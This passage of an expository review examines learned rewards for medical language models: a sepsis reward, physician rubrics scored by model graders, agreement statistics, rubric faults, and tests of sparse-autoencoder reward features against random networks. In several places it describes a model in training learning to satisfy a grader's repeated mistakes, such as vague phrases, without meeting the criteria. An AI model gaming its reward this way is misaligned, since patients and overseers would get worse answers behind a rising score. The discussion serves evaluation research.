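Φ is a potential that is higher when measurements are closer to healthy values. It gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on. C is a penalty that rises with the dose. Without C, the reward would be only potential shaping, and every policy would be equally good apart from effects at the end of the record.

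The language model writes 20 candidates, and a program selects one that balances three measures. One of these is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a target that combines survival with stability of the SOFA score. For sepsis, the selected reward had a correlation of 0.68. (As printed, the formula for the target also treats a SOFA score that improves by two points or more as unstable.)

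No term in the formula refers to death, so this correlation is not true by definition, unlike part of Tan and colleagues' correlation. But it is still not an independent test. The language model receives each measurement's correlation with mortality when it chooses which measurements to include and again when it writes the code. The program then uses survival to choose among the 20 candidates. Xu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the patients to test the reward, which guards against choosing a candidate that did well by luck, but mortality still influenced the design.

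Leaving out mortality does not remove confounding by severity either. In the paper's sample sepsis reward, Φ lies between 0 and 1, so with discounting, its changes over a stay can add or subtract at most 1 point in total. The dose penalty has no such limit. A patient who receives the lowest level of fluid every hour for 72 hours, and no vasopressor, loses about 3.2 points. Patients on higher doses lose more, and they tend to be the sickest. A reward of this form could correlate with survival mainly because it reflects how much treatment each patient received. Calculating the same correlation for the dose penalty alone would show how much Φ adds.

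## Physician-written rubrics: model graders and how far physicians agree with each other

In the sepsis study, a language model scored every discharge summary on the same five-point scale. Other researchers ask physicians to write a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each medical question and to set the points for each criterion. A language model, called the grader, then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the points the answer earns become the reward for training another model. The grader is the learned part of this reward function.

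Most validation work has compared model graders with physicians. Several graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. But physicians often disagree, and a grader that matches them can still be applying a badly written rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

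The grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "true" or "false" with a short explanation. For a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer contains the error. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria marked "true", divided by the highest total an answer could earn. Suppose a rubric offers 7, 5 and 3 points for useful content and takes away 8 for dangerous advice. An answer that earns the 7 and the 5 scores 12/15 = 0.8. If it also contains the dangerous advice, it scores 4/15 ≈ 0.27.

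### Training a model on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such scores into a reward:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. They labelled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). They worded each pitfall as an error to avoid, so an answer that avoids it earns the points.

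Training repeats three steps:

1. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to a question.
2. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer with the question's rubric.
3. The training program makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In the most successful version, the grader read all the criteria together and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula. The rubric therefore guides the reward but does not determine it, and checking the grader's decisions on individual criteria does not test its overall rating.

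Language models wrote most of the rubrics, using reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues used physicians' rubrics in one comparison, training models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing them on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Language model's rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
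| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Language model's rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat a bare rating. Whether physicians had written them made little difference. The last two rows differ by 1.1 points, which is less than the gap between two results for what appears to be the same recipe (35.9% and 37.2%). The importance labels also made little difference. A model trained without them scored 38.8%, and one trained with them scored 37.2%. Similarly, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones in the ventilator study.

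GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the final test. If the trained model had learned to exploit a weakness of this grader, its test score would have risen too. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on science questions and tested it on multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, where such a weakness would help much less. The relative advantage over a bare rating was at most 7% on that test, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The two tests differ in other ways, so the grader may not explain the gap.

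Rubric rewards have since spread. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers their use in open-ended question answering and complex instruction following, with models of up to 235 billion parameters.

### HealthBench's check of its grader

OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades for 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these grades. The 186 physicians, usually two per case, marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Raw agreement would be misleading with one grade so common, so OpenAI used macro-F1 instead.

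Suppose a physician and a grader both judge 100 cases:

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 68 | 11 |
| Grader: not met | 9 | 12 |

The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of cases that the grader and the physician both marked "met", divided by that number plus the number of disagreements: 136 / (136 + 11 + 9) = 0.87. For "not met" it is 24 / (24 + 9 + 11) = 0.55. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.71. The grader agrees with the physician in 80% of cases, but its low F1 score for "not met" shows that it often misses failures. Always answering "met" would give F1 scores of 0.87 and 0, and a macro-F1 of 0.44. Guessing at random in the right proportions would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

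If both raters mark the same share of cases as met, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2. A macro-F1 of 0.71 then corresponds to a kappa of 0.42.

OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians with a macro-F1 of 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 between physicians. These two figures correspond to kappas of about 0.41 and 0.36, so the grader agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other, but neither agreement is high.

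The check covered only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. HealthBench scores depend largely on criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation, and those may be easier or harder to grade.

### Why physicians disagree

Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in grades, while differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient graders were not the main reason for the disagreement.

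Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case and compare it to noise in professional judgement. But their statistical model has no term for the answer being graded, so this share also includes variation from some answers meeting a criterion and others not. The disagreement rate gives a better estimate, which implies that about 60% of all variation in the grades comes from physicians judging the same case differently.

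Disagreement among physicians may come partly from carelessness and partly from considered differences of opinion. To separate the two, researchers would need to have the same physician grade the same case twice, as the medicinal chemists did with repeated pairs of molecules.

The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when there was no uncertainty, but they were no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of its variation.

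Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. This is a problem for training, which bases rewards on differences among answers to the same question. If a model's 16 answers are fairly similar, the reward may depend on criteria that physicians would dispute.

### Newer checks in Japan and China

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medical practice. Two physicians graded an existing AI answer to each conversation, using criteria specific to it. Panel members, including physicians, then settled the two graders' disagreements.

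*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. To check agreement, groups of 90 and 45 physicians each graded the same answers from 11 AI models to 250 cases, which produced 82,500 pairs of decisions.

| Check | Physicians with each other | Graders | Graders compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 3,000 examples | 0.681 | 0.707 | Individual physicians |
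| Japanese adaptation | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851 | Settled grades |
| ClinConsensus | 0.772 on average | 0.759, 0.777 and 0.826 | Each group of physicians |

All figures are macro-F1, which Hisada and colleagues call balanced F1. The Japanese physicians' 0.756 corresponds to a kappa of 0.512.

All nine graders in the Japanese study scored above 0.756, but this does not mean that they were better than the physicians. Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with the settled grades and the physicians with each other, which is a harder test. Suppose two physicians each give the right answer 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases. A grader that is right 85% of the time will then look much better than the physicians, although it is slightly less accurate than either of them. (Physicians marked close to half of the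 Japanese criteria as met, so macro-F1 and raw agreement are nearly the same there.)

The physicians score 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled grades, both above the best model grader, but this comparison doesn't solve the problem because their own grades helped to produce the settled ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer method with three physicians. It compares each of them with a reference built from the other two, and a fourth physician decides wherever those two disagree.

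Hisada and colleagues also tested English-language graders on 412 cases from OpenAI's original check. Agreement between graders and physicians scored 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. In this sample, the graders did worse than a second physician would have, though the sample is small and covers only 52 conversations.

The Chinese comparison is more even because each grader was compared with the same two groups as the physicians were. GPT-5.1 scored 0.759 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.777, both close to the physicians' average of 0.772. After Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on physicians' grades, it reached 0.826. The trained grader could agree with physicians more than they agreed with each other for the same reason that a model of the majority can predict a chemist's choices better than another chemist can. Zheng and colleagues tested it on answers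 from AI models absent from its training data, but that data may have included the same cases and criteria.

Agreement among physicians also varied with the model whose answers they were grading, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. A grader with a score of 0.76 would therefore look better than physicians on Kimi K2.5's answers and worse on DeepSeek V3.2's.

### What it means for a grader to match physicians

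If a model grader agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other, it could replace one member of a panel without making the panel's grades much noisier. This is useful because having physicians grade every answer in a training run would be too expensive. But the grader differs from a physician in several ways that average agreement doesn't show.

One is the grader's strictness. In the Chinese study, GPT-5.1 had nearly the same macro-F1 as the physicians, but it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Strictness does little harm in training if it lowers the reward of all 16 answers equally, but it does more harm if the grader is strict only about certain content, such as advice that an answer implies but does not state.

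It also matters whether mistakes repeat. If three physicians each err 14% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only about 5% of the time. Asking the same grader three times helps much less. In the Japanese study, repeated runs of the main grader gave the same decision on 92% to 94% of criteria. With an error rate of roughly 15% and independent mistakes in each run, two runs would have agreed only about 75% of the time, so most of the grader's mistakes must have recurred.

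A grader's repeated mistakes matter more in training than in a benchmark. A benchmark uses each grading decision once, but training reinforces any kind of answer that reliably earns points. If the grader accepts a vague phrase such as "watch for warning signs" where a physician would expect the specific signs, the model being trained can learn to write the phrase. A second physician with the same overall error rate as the grader would not make the same mistake every time.

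The answers in these checks also came from models that had not been trained against the grader being tested. Researchers could have physicians grade a sample of answers from before and after such training. If the grader's reward rises but the physicians' grades don't, the model has learned to satisfy the grader rather than the criteria.

When physicians disagree because a criterion is unclear, their level of agreement is a low standard for a grader. The grader can match it without working out what the criterion's author meant, because the physicians had not worked it out either.

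### Faults in the criteria

A grader could agree with physicians on every criterion and still produce a bad total score if the rubric itself is flawed. While adapting HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics. One rubric concerned a breastfeeding woman who was taking sertraline for postpartum depression. One of its criteria took 10 points from an answer that recommended skipping or splitting doses without consulting her psychiatrist, but another gave 7 points for suggesting a skipped or split dose. The two criteria came from different physicians. A criterion in another rubric took away 8 points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions, so even a perfectly accurate grader would train a model to leave that advice out.

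A rubric can also be right in one country and wrong in another. In a chest-pain case that Hisada and colleagues first translated without adapting, one criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. When the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the answers met it. Adapting the whole rubric raised one unchanged answer's total score from 0.51 to 0.84. The ranking of the 18 AI models on the benchmark nevertheless stayed much the same, so a stable ranking did not show that individual scores were sound.

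Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for faults more systematically in HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. They used a list of eight faults. Four concern single criteria:

| Fault | Meaning | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by most of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing, or is stricter than the question requires | 65.4% | 55.9% |
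| Subjective | Uses a term such as "clear" without defining it | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Bundled | Combines requirements that could be scored separately | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a fact-check without supplying the facts | 23.3% | 20.6% |

The other four concern whole rubrics: missing criteria, redundant criteria, criteria an answer can satisfy without being any better, and rubrics that give good and bad answers similar scores.

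Language models did all the flagging, and Dixit and Hosseini had no human labels to check the flags against. The models disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault, although the same models agreed well when they graded answers (0.74 to 0.88). The 65.4% rate therefore depends as much on how GPT-5.4 classifies rigidity as on the rubrics. A useful control would be to mix in criteria that physicians had already checked and rewritten. If the models flagged half of those as rigid too, the original rate would be weak evidence that the rubrics are rigid.

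### How bundling changes the total

The evidence about bundling is stronger because Dixit and Hosseini tested its effect on scores. They split each criterion that asked for "at least one of" or "all of" several things into its parts and divided the points equally among them. The same grader then regraded the same answers.

Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for naming at least one of three warning signs, and it is split into three criteria worth 2 points each. An answer that names one sign earns 6 points before the split and 2 after it. If the original criterion instead requires all three signs, an answer that names two earns 0 points before the split and 4 after it. Splitting should lower scores for "at least one of" criteria and raise them for "all of" criteria. For penalties, the effects are reversed.

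As expected, scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points in conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, depending on the answering model and the grader, and rose by 18.9 points in conversations with an "all of" criterion. A grader that had only become stricter or more lenient would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction. The effects partly cancelled across the whole benchmark. With all bundles split, six AI models lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points each and kept their ranking.

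The size of the effect varied between benchmarks. It stayed below one point on *LiveMedBench* (2026), which also uses agreement between two physicians as the standard for its grader. On MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, splitting raised most scores.

These shifts don't show that the original criteria were wrong. A physician who asks for at least one suitable painkiller may not want a model to list three, and splitting the criterion would reward the model for doing so. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that only clinicians can decide which version better reflects an answer's quality. Their experiment shows that the total score depends on the format of the criteria, even when the medical content and the grader stay the same.

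The unchanged ranking is less reassuring for training than for a leaderboard. Training compares different answers to the same question. Under "at least one of three", an answer with one warning sign scores the same as an answer with all three, but after the split it scores a third as much. So two rubrics that rank six finished models identically could train a new model to write quite different answers.

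### Does a higher total mean a better answer?

Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of the Chinese cases and had other physicians grade the answers. These met 34% of the criteria on average, or about 10 out of 30. In the separate check on 250 cases, physicians marked 51% to 54% of the criteria as met in the AI models' answers.

The models may have given better answers, but a busy physician may also write down only the two or three things that matter, while a model covers as much as it can. Because the criteria have equal weight, an answer can make up for a missing diagnosis with several minor points. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious an error is. Ignoring severity could matter, because Hisada and colleagues cite a study with 184 clinician-written criteria in which models most often failed the ones with the highest weights.

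In a direct test, physicians would choose the better of two whole answers without seeing the rubric, and researchers would then check whether that answer had the higher rubric total. Gunjal and colleagues came close to this. They made altered versions of about 3,000 practitioner-approved answers and measured how often a grader preferred the original. Graders of every size did better with a rubric than without one. But deliberate edits may be easier to notice than the differences between two unedited answers. Physicians would find unedited pairs harder to judge and would disagree more often, so several of them would have to compare each pair.

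## Features inside reward models: comparing explanations with those from random networks

A rubric shows which criteria produced a score, but most reward models for language models output only the score. Engineers usually build a reward model by taking a language model, replacing the final stage that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and using the Bradley–Terry formula to train it on people's choices between answers. To find out what the score depends on, researchers take the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), split them into thousands of features, and have another language model describe each one.

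An apt description of a feature is weak evidence that the network learned anything, even when it sounds like a human value, such as respect for privacy. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that features from networks with random weights often got descriptions about as accurate as those for features from trained networks.

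### Splitting a reward into features

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because networks seem to spread each concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts. It turns an activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

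z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, which is active when it is nonzero. This procedure doesn't use human concepts, so a feature may or may not correspond to one.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM on such features. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3 language models, using about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They kept only the activation at the last token of each sentence, often a punctuation mark, because they wanted features of whole sentences instead of single words. In the larger version, each activation has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder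 turns it into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

They then discarded the upper half of the language model and calculated the reward from the features at the end of the answer:

r = Σ w_i z_i

They learned the weights w from about 80,000 preference pairs, while keeping the encoder fixed and letting the layers below it change. A feature may therefore respond to different texts after training.

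The reward is a sum of contributions from the active features, so anyone can see exactly how many points each one added or subtracted. A neural network without this structure doesn't provide that breakdown. But knowing that feature 60427 added points is useful only to someone who knows what that feature responds to.

### Ethical considerations or polite endings?

To describe the features, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on a different preference dataset, collected the texts that activated each feature, and asked the language model GPT-4o what those texts had in common. They show three texts for each feature they present.

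| Feature and description | Weight × 10,000 | A text that fits | A text that fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60427, ethical considerations | +7.1 | A warning never to ask for sensitive information by email | An offer to answer any other questions |
| 5500, general advice | +7.6 | Advice on choosing between two books | A remark that some code is easy to reuse |
| 13950, derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A taunt about dying | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
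| 17289, harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking | None of the three |

The remaining text for the ethics feature is an offer to discuss equality and respect "instead", presumably of whatever the user had asked for. Both this and the offer to answer other questions are typical endings of a polite refusal, so "polite endings" would describe the feature about as well as "ethical considerations". Rewarding ethics would train a quite different model from rewarding polite endings. The remark about reusable code is also an example for a feature described as calculations and programming.

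GPT-4o also rated each feature's consistency from 1 to 5, but it based the ratings on the same texts it used for the description. A stricter test would check whether the description predicts which new texts activate the feature.

Zhang and colleagues found that features more active in preferred answers had positive weights and features more active in rejected answers had negative ones. They took this as support for the model's interpretability. But training would tend to produce this result whatever the features meant. Even a feature for semicolons would tend to get a positive weight if it were active more often in preferred answers.

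*SparseRM* (2025), which describes another reward model built on these features, shows how much their interpretation depends on the reader. Of the ten most important features for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it counts four as directly concerned with whether statements are correct. Their descriptions are "WRONG, untrue remarks", negation or disagreement, joking and pranks, and concluding or summarising statements. The first clearly fits, but the last fits less clearly because a summary can be true or false.

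### The control that SARM did not have

Zhang and colleagues did not run their description procedure on an untrained network or on a model trained with shuffled preferences. The closest comparison they made was a test of accuracy. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 73.6 to 68.4.

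The fall shows that the trained encoder helps the reward model predict preferences, though almost three-quarters of the fall came from two of the six categories, and in mathematics the random version did slightly better (64.5 against 63.9). But the test doesn't show whether the trained encoder's features have better descriptions. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by asking GPT-4o to describe the random version's features too. If GPT-4o had also used the label "ethical considerations" for those features, the label would have been no evidence for the trained encoder.

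That control would still have used a trained language model beneath the random encoder. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model itself.

### Trained and random networks with similar scores

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights
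- a version randomised in the same way, except for the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token) and the matching output weights
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word looked different every time it occurred.

They trained autoencoders on activations from each version, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B described each feature. In the main test, the same model read a description and some texts with marked tokens, and judged whether those tokens activated the feature. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

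In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. So the test can detect features with no describable pattern, but it couldn't separate trained networks from random ones. In smaller models, random networks scored lower relative to trained ones, and earlier research on one-layer models found a clear difference. The gap narrowed as models grew, so the problem may be worse for the larger models that people use in practice.

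Measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations didn't clearly separate the versions either, but the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens did. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later features respond to ideas that many different words can express. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise.

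High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control had high entropy too. Its features were active on many different tokens for no describable reason. The later layers of the trained models stood out because their features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues call entropy only an indirect measure of abstractness. They tested one family of models and used one model to describe the features, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

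Heap and colleagues' result does not directly refute SARM's descriptions, because SARM's features come from the last token of a sentence. In a random network, many of those features might respond only to the punctuation mark, so a random version of SARM could do worse than their random networks did. But SARM's descriptions also passed a weaker test than theirs, so SARM still needs to be compared with a random version.

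### How text structure passes through random weights

A random network processes the same input the same way every time. If the word "warfarin" has its own embedding, random layers will turn that embedding into another list of numbers, mixed with traces of the surrounding words, but the result will be similar whenever the word occurs. An autoencoder can find this pattern and make it a feature. The describing model receives texts that all contain "warfarin" and outputs "mentions of warfarin". The description is correct and predicts new cases well, even though the network has learned nothing about medicine.

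Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few active concepts z, so that x = Dz plus a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

After the multiplication, the same concepts z are still there, combined by the matrix WD instead of D. An autoencoder that could find them before may still be able to find them.

Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, which may make the structure more pronounced. Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random network and found that autoencoders needed fewer active features to rebuild the output than to rebuild the input with the same accuracy, even when the input was pure noise. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve structure from the text or create some of their own.

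A reward model's weights on word-level features could look like a learned value. If preferred answers seldom contain "bomb" or "fraud", a random network with trained reward weights could end up with negative weights on features that respond to those words. GPT-4o might describe these features as "violence" and "crime", and their weights would have the expected sign. But the descriptions would overstate what the model had learned, because a history of bomb disposal would lose points too.

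### The dead salmon

Brain researchers have had a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 study in which a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and supposedly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the emotional content.

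The cause was a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If it tests 10,000 volumes with a 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Some cases in AI have the same cause as the original fMRI result from a dead salmon, and the same correction for multiple comparisons removes them. It doesn't remove the explanations that Heap and colleagues found for random networks. Those explanations predict the features' activity much better than chance, so a test against chance will always find them significant. Explanations of a trained model's features therefore have to be compared with those from random networks.

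### A p-value from random networks

The proposed remedy starts with a statistic that measures how good an explanation is, such as the average accuracy of the feature descriptions. Researchers calculate it for the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on B random networks. The p-value has the same form as the one for repeated shuffles in the sepsis study:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

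Suppose the descriptions for a trained reward model have an average score of 0.80. Researchers analyse 99 random networks, and four of them score 0.80 or more. Then p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

The formula adds 1 to both numbers to include the trained network among the 100. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would rank in the top five 5% of the time.

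With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For SARM, each random network would need its own autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues report 40 GPU-hours for autoencoder training, so 20 random networks would take roughly 800 GPU-hours, not counting the descriptions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The layers that failed may still contain information about sentiment or grammar, but probes can find much of that information in a network that has learned nothing, presumably because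 the words themselves carry it. The trained network's advantage on sentiment grew in later layers, so the test might have detected it with a larger sample.

The difference between a trained network and random ones can be small even when the p-value is small. In one experiment, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations for their names. Probes on the trained model's last layers were only slightly more accurate than those on random versions of the model, but the gap was about 25 standard deviations because the random versions varied so little. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

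A test of the average description score also doesn't validate any particular feature. Testing all 65,536 features separately at the 5% level would let about 3,300 pass by chance, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study.

### Each null model answers a different question

Random weights are only one kind of null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising some of the layers, using a partly trained network, or shuffling labels. Applied to a reward model, the main options would answer these questions:

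| Null model | What a better result for the real model would show |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Some part of the training mattered |
| Embeddings kept, other weights random | The layers add something to what the embeddings already contain |
| Language model before preference training | Preference training mattered |
| Reward model trained on shuffled preferences | It mattered which answers people preferred |

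The place-name experiment kept the embeddings when it randomized the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and 38% after passing through the random layers. Comparing the trained network with this baseline shows how much its trained layers add, whereas a comparison with guessing would also have attributed the embeddings' contribution to those layers.

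The choice of random network matters for SARM because Zhang and colleagues trained its autoencoder on web text before training the model on any preferences. A feature for ethical considerations could easily outperform every fully random network even if human feedback had no part in creating it, because the language model had already learned about ethics from text. The feature's description is therefore little evidence that people's preferences taught the reward model to value ethics. To show that, researchers would have to compare the feature's weight with the weights it gets after training on shuffled preferences.

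### Useful features that any network would have

One reply is that a feature can be useful even if it also appears in random networks. The "warfarin" feature in a random network does detect warfarin. A hospital that wants to know whether a reward model penalizes answers that mention the drug can read the feature's weight, even though a random network would have a similar feature.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that explanations should be judged by their usefulness, but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a null model. If a randomly chosen feature would have served the hospital just as well, the explanation contributed nothing. The reply is strongest for claims about what a model detects, and doesn't help with a claim that a model has learned a value.

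### Changing a feature and measuring the reward

A description of a feature may be accurate even if the feature has little influence on the reward. Researchers can test this influence directly by changing the feature or its weight. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and measured rewards in another dataset. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else.

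Part of this result is guaranteed, because multiplying a weight by c changes the reward by (c − 1) × w × z wherever the feature is active. The result also shows that the feature was active mainly on the intended answers in a dataset that wasn't used to select it. But a feature for polite refusals would have produced the same shift. Zhang and colleagues also pooled the rejected answers to safety questions with answers to all other questions, so a change in the rejected answers might not be visible.

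Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, ran a better-controlled test on a different kind of reward model, one that combines several small reward functions. A router sets the weight of each function for a given prompt. The test used preferences that depend on a stated attribute, such as creativity or clarity. For each attribute, they found the reward function the router used most, then removed the statement of the attribute and raised that function's weight by hand. At full weight, this corrected more than 60% of the choices the model got wrong without the function, and it made few of the correct ones wrong.

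Raising the weights of randomly chosen functions also changed many choices. The matching functions did better, and only this difference is evidence that the functions were matched to the right attributes. The SARM test had no such comparison, but it could have included other features that have similar weights and are active equally often.

Wang and colleagues also tested descriptions on new prompts. One language model described each function from the 20 prompts where the router gave it the most weight, and another judged which of 200 test prompts matched the description. They correlated these judgements with the router's weights. The average correlation was 0.38 for their own model, 0.09 for SARM's features and 0.01 for a random baseline. SARM works differently and Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so the gap may overstate SARM's weakness. One function in their own model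 had a sensible description, about technical advice in software engineering, but the router tended to give it less weight on prompts that matched (a correlation of −0.19).

Interventions can also make an important feature look irrelevant. SARM has several features that penalise harmful instructions, including feature 17289 and one for instructions to commit illegal acts. Setting one feature's weight to zero might not change which answer scores highest, because the other feature still lowers the harmful answer's score. A researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Changing both together would reveal the overlap, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which features to combine.

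### What an expert's label adds

None of these studies had domain experts label the features. Language models wrote the descriptions, and in the study by Wang and colleagues, five people with degrees in computing or linguistics rated how coherent the patterns were. They rated the study's own model significantly higher on coherence, but not significantly higher on the quality of its descriptions.

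If a set of features outperforms a suitable null model, training has contributed something, but the p-value isn't enough to identify what. A specialist can help identify it by labelling the features. Suppose a medical reward model has a feature that a language model describes as "advice about blood thinners". A pharmacist who reads the texts that activate it might notice that they all warn against doubling a missed dose, and that none are about routine monitoring. Researchers can then test this narrower label.

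The pharmacist could test their label for a feature by writing pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in medical meaning, such as "take a double dose of warfarin if you miss one" and "never take a double dose of warfarin if you miss one". A feature that only detects the drug's name will respond to both. Other pairs could express the warning without the word "never", to rule out a feature that only detects that word. If the pharmacist's label predicts the feature's responses to new pairs better than the language model's label does, the pharmacist's knowledge has improved the explanation.

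The pharmacist should also label features from random networks, which could serve as decoys like the decoy reward tables for intensivists. A pharmacist may find medical themes in these features where a linguist would find grammatical ones. If the labels for random features predicted new pairs as well as the labels for the reward model's features did, the pairs would be too easy.

A specialist can also judge whether the reward should depend on the feature at all. For example, a language model can report that a feature is active on offers of further help and has a positive weight, but a clinician should judge whether such an offer improves an answer to a patient or only makes it sound better.
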